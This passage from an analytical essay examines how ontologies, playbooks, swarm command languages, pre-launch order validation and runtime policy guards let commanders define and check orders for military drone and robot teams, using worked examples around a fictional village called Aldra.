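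Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, later listed five things a supervisor can hand over: a goal, a plan, actions or states to avoid, actions or states to include, and a policy that assigns values to outcomes. A subordinate told to avoid something must do so if possible and report if it is impossible, while a subordinate given a policy tries to get the most value. The platoon leader's village ban was a prohibition, but the penalty map turned it into a policy without her knowing. Miller's prototype handled only plans and actions or states to include, though he thought adding prohibitions would take fairly small changes to the screen and the planner.

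In that prototype, an operator who chose the play "Airfield Denial" also had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that an evaluation of a later system supported using plays to manage a dozen simulated vehicles in base defence. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes how software in the same system monitors each play after the operator calls it and alerts her if a vehicle will arrive late. This is decent evidence that people can command a group of machines through plays, but it doesn't show how much the definitions behind the plays contributed.

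### From a copyable thing to a military play

One manufacturer's software may be unable to interpret much of a task tree written for another's planner. In *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration*, Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues criticise research on playbooks for lacking well-defined terms, even for "play". Their ontology, OPTaC, is meant to define such terms for US Army drone teams that one or two soldiers would control. The group includes ontologists at the University at Buffalo, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a member of the Army's aviation programme office.

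OPTaC builds on existing ontologies. Its top layer is Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which supplies the most general terms, along with relations such as "participates in". According to *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024), BFO was the first top-level ontology to become an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-2. The middle layer is the Common Core Ontologies (CCO), a suite of eleven ontologies that has been openly available since 2017, according to *The Common Core Ontologies* (Jensen, De Colle and colleagues, 2024). *Middle Architecture Criteria* (2024) compares a top-level ontology to a programming language and a mid-level one to its libraries of ready-made code. US defence and intelligence agencies adopted both BFO and CCO as baseline standards in January 2024, according to *Capabilities* (2024).

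Here is the route from BFO down to a surveillance play. Each term keeps everything above it and adds something.

| Term | Layer | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generically dependent continuant | BFO | It lasts through time and can exist in several copies. |
| Information content entity | CCO | It is about something. |
| Directive information content entity | CCO | It prescribes a process. |
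| Plan | CCO | It prescribes intentional acts through which an agent expects to achieve an objective. |
| Play | OPTaC | The acts form a pattern, specify roles, and aim to reach a goal reliably against competition. |
| Military play | OPTaC | Every act is an act of military force or part of one. |
| Intelligence gathering military play | OPTaC | The goal is to gather intelligence. |
| Surveillance military play | OPTaC | The goal is an act of surveillance. |

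The top row has a practical use for soldiers. The platoon leader may carry a play on a printed card while the drone has it in memory. In BFO's terms, the card and the drone's memory are two carriers of one play, so what she learned in training and what the drone executes can be the same play. If a developer edits the drone's file and nobody reprints the card, the two carry different plays under the same title.

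In CCO, an act is intentional if an agent helps to cause it and an agent involved holds a directive that prescribes it. A drone's left turn therefore counts as intentional if the drone's stored plan prescribes it, whether or not the drone has a mind. But a plan also requires an agent that "expects" to achieve something, and OPTaC's account of competition requires agents that "intend" goals. An engineer still has to choose what in the drone's software would count as expecting or intending.

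In OPTaC, a plan counts as a play only if it involves competition between agents. Two agents compete when one reaching its goal would rule out the other's goal or make it less likely, harder or less valuable. Kasmier and colleagues would like people to use OPTaC in disaster relief too, but a flood is not an agent. A plan that counts as a play in hostile territory would therefore not count as one in a flood, even with the same three drones in the same roles. This kind of problem stays hidden until somebody writes the definition out, but they could easily fix it by loosening the definition or adding a related term.

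The wording of "military play" could also mislead a soldier. OPTaC divides military plays into four kinds: effects on an enemy, sustainment, intelligence gathering and movement. Delivering water would count as sustainment, so "act of military force" has to cover much more than shooting, which most people would not guess from the label.

### Roles and the authority behind them

In BFO, a thing has a role because of its circumstances, while its capabilities depend on how it is built. A drone can lose its role as a relay when someone reassigns it, though its radio stays the same. OPTaC and CCO use three connected terms to define who gets a role and how.

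An action regulation is an instruction from somebody exercising authority that requires, prohibits or permits an act. A team member role is one that an agent has because an authority assigned it such regulations and expects it to apply them in the team's work. An authority role is one that its holder exercises by creating, changing, transferring or cancelling regulations or other authority roles. The holder has it because others collectively accept that the holder's directives bind them.

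The relay drone in a search team, for instance, would be required to keep the other members in contact with their base, and would probably be permitted to change its altitude, signal strength and radio frequency to do so. "UAV 3 must not fly above Aldra" is also an action regulation, one that prohibits an action. In SAIL, a work agreement binds a machine only after its software returns Accept, whereas an action regulation in OPTaC binds the drone because the platoon leader has an authority role. OPTaC's approach suits rules of engagement better, but the definition makes no provision for the drone's software to signal that the battery is too low to comply.

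These definitions don't restrict authority to people. OPTaC counts autonomous drones among its agents, and any agent with the flight leader role also has an authority role. So a drone that took over as flight leader could, by definition, issue binding orders to its wingmen, including human ones, if the others accepted this. An army that doesn't want that has to add an axiom forbidding it. No sensor detects "collective acceptance", so in practice a person would enter it as a fact.

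### Losing the search drone

The main example in OPTaC is a search and rescue play for three drones. One serves as the communication relay, another flies search patterns with its sensors, and another grapples and lifts the equipment that the team is looking for. The play refers only to roles, so the roles go to whichever drones have the right capabilities. Suppose the platoon has lost a radio in the orchards outside Aldra and has this invented fleet:

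| Drone | Can relay | Can search | Can lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAV 1 | yes | yes | no |
| UAV 2 | no | yes | no |
| UAV 3 | no | yes | yes |
| UAV 4 (in reserve) | yes | no | no |

Only UAV 3 can lift, so it gets the retrieval role. With UAV 4 in reserve, only UAV 1 can relay, which leaves UAV 2 to search. The ontology could express the requirement for the search role like this:

Drone ⊓ ∃hasCapability.SearchSensing ⊑ SearchCandidate

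Any drone with a search-sensing capability is a candidate for the search role. A reasoner can then derive the candidates for each role from the fleet's records.

Now UAV 2 hits a power line. The only idle drone, UAV 4, cannot search, so it cannot replace UAV 2 directly. But it can take over as relay from UAV 1, which is then free to search, and the team is complete again. A playbook that named particular drones would have needed a separate play for this case.

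Without UAV 4, one drone would have to take two roles. OPTaC allows this, since a team member needs at least one role but may have more. UAV 3 could search first and lift afterwards. According to the table, UAV 1 could both relay and search, but the relay probably has to stay high over the hills while the search drone flies low along the orchards, and UAV 1 can't be in both places. The list of capabilities doesn't show this conflict, so an engineer has to state it separately, for instance as an axiom that no drone has both roles during the same flight.

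Losing UAV 3 is worse because no other drone in the team can lift. Kasmier and colleagues suggest that the team could query the playbook for another play that fits its remaining capabilities, or request a new member. UAVs 1, 2 and 4 could still run a surveillance play, find the radio and watch it until soldiers fetch it. Because of the open-world assumption, though, a reasoner won't conclude that no other drone can lift unless someone has declared the list of drones complete and recorded which capabilities each one lacks. The records also have to be current, since a drone with a broken gripper will be listed as able to lift until someone changes its entry.

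OPTaC is a proposal, and Kasmier and colleagues describe no trial of it with soldiers, real drones or a simulator. They offer definitions, diagrams and competency questions, such as which play a team is running and who has which role. They also claim that labelling plays with the ontology "generates a shared understanding" because people and machines can both read the result. Giving both sides the same text doesn't seem enough for that, since a soldier can read it and still think "military force" means shooting.

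### Steering a flock

Plays suit small teams in which each member has its own part. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* that members of a swarm are alike in expertise, role and responsibility. If one drone in three hundred crashes, nobody has to work out which drone can replace it. But the operator can't talk to three hundred drones one by one, so she needs words for what the group is doing.

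*Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) presents a general ontology for human-agent teams and applies it to a swarm that moves like a flock being herded. The "sheep" are simple robots, and the "sheepdog" is a smarter robot that moves them by approaching them. The operator is the farmer, who decides where the flock should go.

Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022) describe the standard model, in which each sheep is attracted to the centre of its local group and repelled by the other sheep and the dog. The dog collects strays until the sheep are within a set radius, then drives the flock. The mission is complete when the flock's centre comes within a set distance of the goal. Citing *Onto4MAT*, Hepworth and colleagues suggest that the mission's context could consist of the characteristics of the dog, the sheep and the environment, together with the user's priorities.

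An operator using these terms would speak mostly about the state of the flock and what matters to her, and rarely about who has which job. *Onto4MAT* uses a shepherding scenario to illustrate how its general terms apply to a particular case. The scenario can show that the vocabulary covers that case, but an experiment would be needed to test whether the vocabulary helps operators command a swarm better.

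JSwarm, a related command language, goes into more detail about what an operator might actually say. Its designers, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022), in *JSwarm*, took the idea from Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory with only three main verbs: do, go and come. Movement in the shepherding model also comes in three kinds, so "come" stands for attraction, "go" for repulsion and "do" for staying put. A supporting verb adds the specific meaning. For example:

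`Dog1.Come((x=40,y=40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

This tells Dog1 to get to the point (40, 40) within 30 seconds and spend 20 seconds collecting sheep 5. The zeros mean "no delay", and NULL means the collecting has no separate location. JSwarm also has sentences for intents, such as "herd this group", and for states, such as "the dog has been driving the flock for a minute". So the operator can set a goal, dictate a single movement, or read a running log of what the dog is doing. The supporting verbs can come from an ontology, which engineers can replace for a new domain without changing the grammar.

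The appeal of JSwarm is that each sentence maps directly onto the forces that move the robots, so nothing should get lost in translation. But a force is not a rule. The model adds up its forces, each with a weight:

F = w₁ × (pull towards the goal) + w₂ × (push away from Aldra)

If Aldra is directly in the way, with a weighted pull of 1.0 and a weighted push of 0.6, the drone still advances on the village with a net force of 0.4. None of JSwarm's sentence types can express "must not". An engineer could add "avoid" as a supporting verb, but it would still have to be converted into a force, so the village ban would again be a preference, as it was on the penalty map.

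Even three verbs can cause confusion. The mapping defines "go" as repulsion, but in one of the published examples Sheep4 has to "go" to the point (50, 70) to escape the dog. Most English speakers would read this as movement towards the point.

The worked log also puts the driving point on the wrong side of the flock. To drive a flock, the dog must get behind it, with the sheep between itself and the goal. The flock's centre is at (50, 50) and the last leg, "towards the goal", runs to (100, 100), so the driving point should have coordinates below 50. The log gives (75, 75), from where the dog would push the sheep away from the goal. This is probably just a slip in an example, but a grammar check wouldn't catch it, because every line of the log is grammatical and corresponds to a possible movement.

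Abbass and colleagues demonstrate JSwarm with only that scenario and leave studies with people to future work. They add that such a study would need a complicated task, because people wouldn't need explanations from the dog in a simple one.

### Do the terms stand for things or for concepts?

Kasmier and colleagues call OPTaC a realist ontology, meaning that its terms are supposed to represent types of things as they are in reality. They take this principle from BFO. An older view goes back to the computer scientist Tom Gruber, who in the early 1990s described an ontology as the specification of a conceptualisation, or the way some group of people divides up its subject. A realist takes "wingman role" to stand for a kind of role that pilots and drones actually have, whereas on Gruber's view it stands for what a certain group of users means by a wingman.

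The choice between the two views matters when people disagree about which axioms to write. It does not affect what a reasoner derives from the axioms once they are written.

Kasmier and colleagues mention flying behind the leader and guarding the rear as duties a wingman might have. Suppose a helicopter pilot uses "wingman" in that sense, while the drone section she works with uses it for a drone that flies ahead and scouts. If she radios "UAV 3, wingman," she wants the drone behind her, but the section would think she wants it to scout ahead.

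A realist would conclude that the two kinds of wingman are two roles, whatever anyone calls them, because their duties differ. The ontology would then contain a "rear guard role" and a "forward scout role", and the word "wingman" would either be dropped or refer to only one of them. Every order would have a single meaning, but somebody would have to be retrained. If "wingman" came to mean the forward scout and the pilot forgot her retraining, UAV 3 would fly ahead and leave nobody behind her, although she would think it was there.

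Someone who follows Gruber can say that neither user is wrong. Engineers would write down both vocabularies and a mapping between them, and the software would interpret "wingman" according to who is speaking. The pilot can then use the word in her own sense, and UAV 3 goes to the rear. But the drone section, listening on the same channel, sees its drone fly in what looks like the wrong direction. Also, if every pair of groups needs its own mapping, n groups need n(n − 1)/2 mappings, which is 45 for ten groups. Mapping each group to one common vocabulary takes only ten, but then everyone has to agree on that vocabulary, which is more or less what the realists were asking for.

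Realism is the stronger position when a disagreement is about facts. A map that shows a bridge the river has washed away is wrong, and nobody should preserve it as an alternative conceptualisation. Kasmier and colleagues also point to biomedicine, where realist principles have produced widely used ontologies. That shows the method is practical, but it's weaker support for an ontology of plays. Unlike a cell, which exists whatever biologists call it, an authority role exists, by CCO's definition, only because people accept it. Miller and colleagues sound closer to Gruber when they describe a task as a range of behaviours "we have agreed to label" with a name.

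A realist can reply that agreements are real too. Once an army has agreed on what a wingman must do, there is a fact about the role that a pilot can get wrong. This seems right, but if the pilot's unit and the drone section each have a settled practice, there are two real roles, and studying them more closely won't show which one should be called "wingman".

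## Can an ontology show that an order is sound before a machine carries it out?

Once a commander has put an order into defined terms, software can check it for mistakes before the machine sets off. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, have worked towards this since 1994, in what they now call the Ethical Control project. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) argue in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the missile maker Raytheon, that if planners validate the form and meaning of a well-structured order, commanders can be confident that distant machines "will do what they are told to do" and won't do what the order forbids.

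The project grew out of the school's work on underwater robots. The first, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s. Its top layer of software was meant to replace a submarine's commanding officer and reasoned in predicate logic, the general logic of "all" and "some". Phoenix worked, but the researchers realised that there is no general way to prove such a controller correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they divided each mission into a finite set of phases, each of which ended in success or failure. They could then prove a mission correct by checking every possible outcome.

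In the early 2010s they decided that larger and more powerful robots would need ethical constraints in the mission software itself, so they added a third outcome to success and failure, "exception", for cases such as an actual or impending breach of a constraint. If a drone's launch phase succeeds, the mission moves to the next phase. If it fails, the drone goes to troubleshooting, and after an exception it holds and waits for instructions.

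The scheme is kept simple so that software can check all of it. A mission with eight phases, each entered at most once, has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, and a computer can check them all in moments. Loops remove that limit, because a machine could repeat "search again" forever. Brutzman and colleagues therefore want every loop to have a stopping condition, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a low battery.

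### From a flow diagram to a simulated mission

A planner draws the mission's phases and branches as a flow diagram, then writes the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured vocabulary with terms close to ordinary naval usage. AVCL holds both the orders and the record of what the vehicle did, and converters can translate it into different robots' command languages. A first automatic check catches errors of form, such as a missing entry or a number outside its permitted range.

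Some terms in AVCL's vocabulary are imprecise. The goal type "SampleEnvironment" also has to cover scanning the sea for ships, which Brutzman and colleagues admit is awkward. "MonitorTransmissions" doesn't distinguish sending from receiving, which matters a lot to a commander who has ordered radio silence.

A converter next turns the AVCL mission into OWL statements that use the terms of the Mission Execution Ontology. The ontology's main concepts are mission, goal, intended outcome, constraint, end condition, vehicle and vehicle feature. A reasoner checks the statements for contradictions, and planners query them in SPARQL, a language for this type of data.

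The queries catch a kind of mistake that the reasoner misses. Suppose an axiom requires every goal to have a branch for failure, and a planner forgets to enter one for "search the bay". The reasoner will infer that some unnamed branch exists and report no error, just as it did with the drone that had no named operator. A query for the failure branch of "search the bay" returns nothing, so the planner can see that the branch is missing.

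In the last step, the school's AUV Workbench program simulates the AVCL mission using a model of how the vehicle moves through water. If the simulated mission goes wrong, the planners revise the order and begin again.

### Four missions at sea

Brutzman and colleagues designed four missions of increasing difficulty to test the method.

| Mission | What the machine has to do | What the mission tests |
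| --- | --- | --- |
| Sailor Overboard | Find a sailor in the water and track the sailor until rescue | Three-outcome logic close to the ship, where a person can take over at once |
| Lifeboat Tracking | Find and follow a lifeboat beyond the horizon, and relay messages | Repeated tasks at long range, with default behaviour in case contact drops |
| Pirate Boats Attack | Overtake pirates who are chasing a merchant ship, warn them, and attack if a commander authorises it | Slow escalation to lethal force over a long period |
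| Hospital Ship EM Decoy | Respond to a warship's electromagnetic signals coming from a hospital ship | Deception by an enemy |

When the machine runs low on ammunition in the pirate mission, someone has to decide whether it should fight to the end or stand in reserve, because logic won't settle the question.

The decoy mission has two versions, and in both an enemy has planted a warship's signals on a friendly hospital ship. In the first, the machine senses a threat, decides and acts, so it attacks the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In the second, the machine must compare the signals with other evidence of the ship's identity, and a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. No authorisation comes, so the machine reports the threat and starts to look for the real enemy.

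The better version avoids the disaster because it includes an identity check and a human decision. A reasoner alone wouldn't detect that planners had left both out, because "attack any ship that emits a warship's signals" contains no contradiction. Even an axiom that requires human authorisation for every lethal goal wouldn't change this, since the reasoner would infer that some unnamed authorisation exists. Planners would have to query the order for the two steps to find that they were missing.

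The 2020 report covers every stage of the method only for Sailor Overboard. For the other three missions, it gives descriptions and flow diagrams and refers readers to a project website for the rest. According to the report, the method, including validation with the ontology, still needs to be demonstrated for all the missions. The report also leaves the formal definition of "constraint" to future work, which is a large omission for a project about constraints. In a summary also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman writes that the ontology's concepts have been demonstrated in tests and simulation and that field experiments are the next aim.

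### A contradiction that depends on the map

The platoon leader outside Aldra can use the same kind of check. Suppose she orders UAV 3 to fly over a pump house by 06:00 and forbids it to fly above the village. The pump house is in the orchards. To test the order, we describe a world in which the drone has carried it out exactly, then use a reasoner to determine whether that world is possible.

| Statement | In logical notation | Where it comes from |
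| --- | --- | --- |
| UAV 3 flies over the pump house. | fliesOver(UAV3, PumpHouse) | The goal |
| UAV 3 does not fly over Aldra. | ¬fliesOver(UAV3, Aldra) | The forbidden zone |
| Whatever flies over a thing flies over the place that contains it. | fliesOver ∘ locatedIn ⊑ fliesOver | A general rule |
| The pump house is in the orchards. | locatedIn(PumpHouse, Orchards) | The map |
| The orchards are in Aldra. | locatedIn(Orchards, Aldra) | The map |

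(Read ∘ as "followed by". The third line then says that if X flies over Y, and Y is located in Z, X flies over Z.)

The reasoner derives from the goal, the general rule and the location of the pump house that UAV 3 flies over the orchards. It then applies the rule again and derives that UAV 3 flies over Aldra. The order forbids that, so the reasoner reports a contradiction, and the platoon leader can change the order before the drone takes off.

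Without the last line, the reasoner can still derive that UAV 3 flies over the orchards, but nothing connects the orchards to the village, so the order passes. It would also pass if an engineer had copied the boundary from a map on which Aldra ends at the last house. The platoon leader, who counts the orchards as part of the village, would then have a validated order that sends the drone where she told it not to go. The reasoner makes no mistake in either case, because it works only with the geography that somebody has entered.

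The deadline needs more than logic. Say the drone launches at 05:50, the pump house is 9 kilometres away and the drone flies at 12 metres per second:

9,000 m ÷ 12 m/s = 750 s = 12 min 30 s

The drone would arrive at 06:02:30, after the 06:00 deadline. A reasoner can detect this conflict if somebody enters the arrival time, but standard OWL can't calculate that time from distance and speed. Route-planning software or a simulator has to do that. If nobody runs one, an order that the drone can't carry out on time will appear consistent.

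### When nobody knows whether civilians are there

Missing information becomes more dangerous when a machine can use force. Suppose UAV 3 carries a munition, and the platoon leader has authorised it to strike a truck by the bridge unless civilians are near. The camera has detected no civilians, but smoke covers the bridge and could be hiding some.

Under OWL's open-world assumption, it is then unknown whether civilians are present. In much control software, by contrast, a programmer might create a true/false variable, `civilians_present`, set it to false at the start, and have the camera software change it to true when it detects somebody. With smoke over the bridge, the variable stays false, and the program treats the area as empty.

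It would be easy to conclude that the open-world reading is the safe one, but that depends on how the engineer writes the rule. Here is what happens when there is no information about civilians:

| Rule | Missing fact treated as false | Missing fact treated as unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire if civilians are present. | The rule doesn't stop the strike. | The rule doesn't stop the strike. |
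| Fire only if civilians are absent. | The drone may fire. | The drone holds fire. |

Most people take the two rules to mean the same thing. The drone holds fire only if the engineer used the one that requires evidence of absence and also kept "unknown" separate from "false".

A programmer could also get the cautious result by accident. If the variable were called `area_clear` and started as false, the same smoke would keep the drone from firing. Whether the drone attacks could therefore depend on a variable name that the programmer probably chose in a few seconds.

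An engineer who connects an ontology to control code therefore has to specify what the code does when the answer is "unknown". The Naval Postgraduate School's third outcome suits this case well. If the software can't establish whether civilians are present, the phase ends in an exception and the drone waits for a person.

Someone also has to define what counts as evidence that no civilians are present. The rule might accept a complete search of everything within 100 metres of the truck that found nobody in the last two minutes. This is again a closed-world assumption, but a deliberate one, limited to a small area and a short time. Because the search must find nobody at all, the system doesn't need to determine who is a civilian, a legal status that no sensor measures.

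### Policies that apply during the mission

A check before launch can use only what planners know at that point, but policy systems keep checking while the machine operates. One of them, KAoS, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, represents its policies in OWL. An administrator can permit an action, forbid it, require it or waive a requirement.

Each policy applies to a class of actions in the ontology. "UAV 3 must not fly above Aldra" forbids every action that is a flight, has UAV 3 as its performer and takes place above Aldra. If the ontology records the orchards as part of Aldra, the ban also covers flights above them, so nobody has to list each case. An obligation works similarly, but an event triggers it. For example, when UAV 3 detects a person near the bridge, it must notify the platoon leader.

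Policies can conflict. Suppose a battalion policy permits surveillance drones to fly above any village at night. After dark, both that permission and the platoon leader's ban apply to UAV 3. KAoS can find the overlap by comparing the two classes of actions, and it uses priorities assigned by administrators to decide which policy takes precedence. If the battalion's permission has the higher priority, the drone may cross Aldra, and the platoon leader needs to know before dusk that the ban has been overridden.

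During the mission, programs called guards enforce the policies. When the drone's route software requests a flight above Aldra, the guard checks the request against the policies and blocks it. An administrator also has to decide whether the system allows or refuses, by default, actions that no policy covers.

The guard can stop only the requests that reach it. If the wind pushes UAV 3 over Aldra, no program has requested that flight, so the guard has nothing to block. The guard also needs a link between "above Aldra" and the drone's coordinates, much like a semantic anchor. If the boundary in that link is wrong, the guard will still enforce it.

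### How much confidence does a valid order deserve?

The project's claim runs together several things that a commander might want to know. They need different kinds of evidence.

| Question | What could answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the order contradict itself or the recorded facts? | A reasoner |
| Does "Aldra" cover the ground that the platoon leader means? | Checking the boundary with her, then testing it on the drone |
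| Is the order lawful? | A commander, with legal advice |
| Will this drone do what the order says? | Simulation and tests of the drone itself |

A reasoner is very good at checking whether an order is consistent. Contradictions are fairly common in complicated orders, and people are bad at spotting a clash between, say, paragraph 3 and paragraph 19. But a consistent order can still have the wrong village boundary, as with the orchards.

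An order can be logically consistent but unlawful, such as "Sink every vessel in the harbour". Brutzman and colleagues say that planners can write rules of engagement into a mission as safe zones, time limits and required permissions, then use queries to check whether the order meets them. A query can confirm that an attack phase includes a step for human authorisation, but it can't establish whether the planners' rules capture what the law requires. Some legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, also depend on circumstances that nobody knows when the order is written.

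Whether the machine will carry out the order faithfully depends on its software, because the ontology only describes the mission, while the vehicle runs a program. Brutzman and colleagues recognise this gap, observing that system designers can state their requirements and programmers can explain how they wrote the code, but the two accounts often don't even use the same terms.

They reply that validation is one of several steps. Simulation would come next, followed by a qualification process modelled on the cards that sailors complete to show they can do a job. Testers would deliberately try to make each machine violate its constraints, and would keep a record for every version of its hardware and software. The proposed levels follow the four missions, so a machine qualified to help rescue a sailor beside the ship would need a further qualification before it could use force against a deceptive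 enemy.

They also want digital signatures on orders, so that a vehicle can confirm that an order came from its commander and hasn't been altered. Most of all, they insist that people remain responsible and that algorithms can't take over that responsibility. A commander should approve an order only if she understands it and believes her team can carry it out.

This is a good reply to the charge that the project mistakes logic for safety, but it changes the claim. The report's main research question is "Can qualified robots correctly follow human orders?", and its answer is yes. That answer depends mostly on the word "qualified", and the process for qualifying a robot was still a recommendation in 2020. Simulation may also miss a grounding error. If the simulator uses the same boundary for Aldra as the ontology, the drone will avoid the village in every simulated flight and still cross the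 orchards in the real one.

In another project summary, Brutzman argues that no such experiment can be repeated without a common strategy for storing orders, vehicle tracks and sensor records.

The current page for the Naval Postgraduate School's project, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, still includes the claim about commanders' confidence. The project's long-term aim is to show that no technological limitation prevents people from applying to robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans. The published work supports a narrower claim, that software can find contradictions and missing branches in an order if people have described the mission and its surroundings well enough.

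### Orders that leave room for initiative

Everything so far assumes that commanders make their decisions before the machine needs them. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) defends deciding in advance as a way to keep people responsible for machines that act too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to supervise. Its "advance control directive" is modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. Commanders and experts would take the time to settle beforehand what an autonomous system may do in various circumstances.

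They would prepare by watching the system in simulation at a speed people can follow. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up an undersea patrol in which little happens for weeks. The directive would work as a contract, which investigators could examine after an incident. Devitt proposes only a method and leaves the specific legal and operational limits to others. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for this method.

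Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase differently. They base it on mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and limits and lets them work out how to achieve that purpose. The more familiar standard, meaningful human control, requires a person to supervise the machine and be able to intervene. They argue that this requirement is unrealistic when an enemy is jamming the radio, and that it gives up much of the benefit of autonomy.

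One illustration is a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If it leaves the route and this adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message fails because it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the message gets through.

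Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative that commanders want from human subordinates. But "notify me" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "ask me and wait", and the commander never says what to do if no message can get through. It is also unclear whether two detours of 4 per cent each would need a report.

A reasoner would find no contradiction here. For this order, drawing the Naval Postgraduate School's flow diagram would have been more useful than the logical check that follows it, because the planner would have had to draw a branch for "notification fails" and might well have noticed the problem.

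The more freedom a commander gives a machine to find its own solution, the fewer of its possible actions anyone can check in advance. This limits the method of Brutzman and colleagues, who describe it as mission command yet want precise, unambiguous orders with outcomes that software can test exhaustively. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that an ontology such as *Onto4MAT* could encode the commander's intent and constraints in a form the machine can use. They also upgrade an earlier assessment of whether machines can work within a commander's intent, from "yes and no" to "yes". They base this partly on a story they wrote themselves, which is weak evidence because they decided how the vehicle would behave.

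If a machine may relax some of its limits when nobody answers the radio, the ontology would have to mark which ones before the machine leaves. The vehicle exceeded a limit on travel time, which most commanders would accept. They would find it much harder to accept a drone applying the same reasoning to the ban on flying over Aldra, so the two limits would need different markings.

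## Can operator and machine settle meanings by talking?

A commander who marks a limit as firm or flexible before take-off relies on those words meaning the same thing once the drone is in the air. Lynn, Latiff and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations* that the meaning often changes. On their account, people build concepts while they talk, according to their goals and the situation, rather than assigning values to existing variables, so a fixed set of definitions will lag behind what its users mean.

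Their main example is the word "near". Suppose a drone is one mile from a target. If its task is to listen to the target's radio, which it can do from up to 1.8 miles away, it is near. If its task is to find the target with a camera that works within 0.9 miles, or to identify it with one that works within 0.3 miles, it isn't. An ontology that defined "near" as "within half a mile" would be wrong for all three tasks.

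People also combine parts of familiar concepts to make sense of something new. Anyone who reads that a "greeble" is on the table will assume that a greeble is small enough to fit there. One scene can also fit two concepts equally well. In a staggered formation of three drones, one pilot could describe the middle drone as "between" the others and another could describe it as "beside" them, and neither would be wrong.

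Lynn and colleagues propose a more flexible ontology called ECCO. It represents "between" as a probability distribution over angles and distances instead of a hard boundary, and software scores how well a scene fits it. ECCO can also add new terms. If several drones take up positions around a building and no existing term fits, it can combine "wall formation", which covers several drones, with "above", which covers a point of interest. It uses the observed positions as a first estimate and prompts the operator for a name, and she answers "surround". But one example doesn't show whether three drones would still surround the building, or how far apart they could be.

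In a simulator, the ECCO prototype correctly answered whether a drone was near each of three targets as its mission changed. The prototype treats "near" as a function with three inputs: two objects and a critical distance, which it looks up from the sensor that the mission requires. This makes "near" a variable to be given a value, which Lynn and colleagues say a human concept is not. The demonstration therefore supports only the more modest claim that a definition can leave a value to be set by the mission. Somebody still had to enter the critical distances (0.3, 0.9 and 1.8) beforehand, and conversation becomes useful when nobody has done so.

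### A sentence that people and software both read

To change a definition by talking, an operator needs a language that she can read and the software can process. One candidate is Controlled English, or CE, which came out of the International Technology Alliance, a research programme of the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. It is a controlled natural language, a cut-down form of English with a grammar strict enough for software. For example:

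```
conceptualise a ~ drone ~ D that is an aircraft.
```

The tildes mark a new term, and D stands for any drone. The formal reading is Drone ⊑ Aircraft, the first line of the small ontology about D7 and Aldra. Braines, Bhattal and colleagues, in *Agile development of ontologies through conversation*, describe a program that converts CE to OWL. For this sentence, its output would look like this:

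```
<owl:Class rdf:ID="drone">
  <rdfs:subClassOf rdf:resource="#aircraft"/>
</owl:Class>
```

Both versions state the same axiom, but few platoon leaders would want to check the second one.

The converter turns CE concepts into OWL classes, CE properties into OWL properties, and named things into instances. Braines and colleagues tried it on a large CE model of surveillance sensors and their capabilities. The resulting ontology had 115 classes and 18 properties and loaded without error in a standard ontology editor. However, the converter leaves out CE's rules, because the CE software keeps no description of them that another program could inspect. This is a substantial loss, since users often express what they know as rules.

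### Adding a term in the field

In a flood-relief example from Braines and colleagues, a field worker needs buildings that can shelter people and hold supplies. She types that she needs to identify possible staging areas, and the software replies that it doesn't understand. It has no concept with that name, and it interprets messages by the words they contain, ignoring grammar. She then explicitly tells it to create a new concept called "possible staging area". The software shows her the CE sentence it has produced and adds the term to the ontology when she confirms it.

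The term has no content yet. She asks for sites nearby and learns of seven schools within 10 kilometres, because the ontology lists a school as a kind of site. The records don't give the size of the buildings. But she knows that schools with many pupils usually have a big hall for assemblies, so she types a rule that any school with more than 1,000 students is a possible staging area. In logical notation:

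School ⊓ ∃students.(> 1000) ⊑ PossibleStagingArea

She confirms the software's CE version of the rule, and an alert tells her that there are three possible staging areas in her vicinity.

This is a good answer to the objection that an ontology must lag behind its users. The field worker built the concept during the conversation from her goal and some local knowledge, and the software could use it at once.

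But the rule leaves out part of her reasoning. She inferred from the number of pupils that the school had a big hall, and from the hall that it had space for supplies, but the rule records only the number of pupils and the conclusion. It will therefore still recommend a school with 1,200 pupils whose hall is flooded. The software could also send the alert to other users, who would see "possible staging area" without knowing that it meant "school with a lot of pupils". If a partner's system loads the ontology after conversion to OWL, it gets the term without the rule. OWL 2 could express this particular rule, but the converter doesn't produce it.

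Settling meanings by talking also depends on the field worker reading what she confirms. In the published dialogue, the software's version of the rule ends with "possibly staging area", a term that nobody has defined, and the user says yes. This is surely a typing error by the researchers, but a program that compares terms letter by letter would treat it as a different concept, and a tired person in a flood could easily miss it.

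### What happened when people tried it

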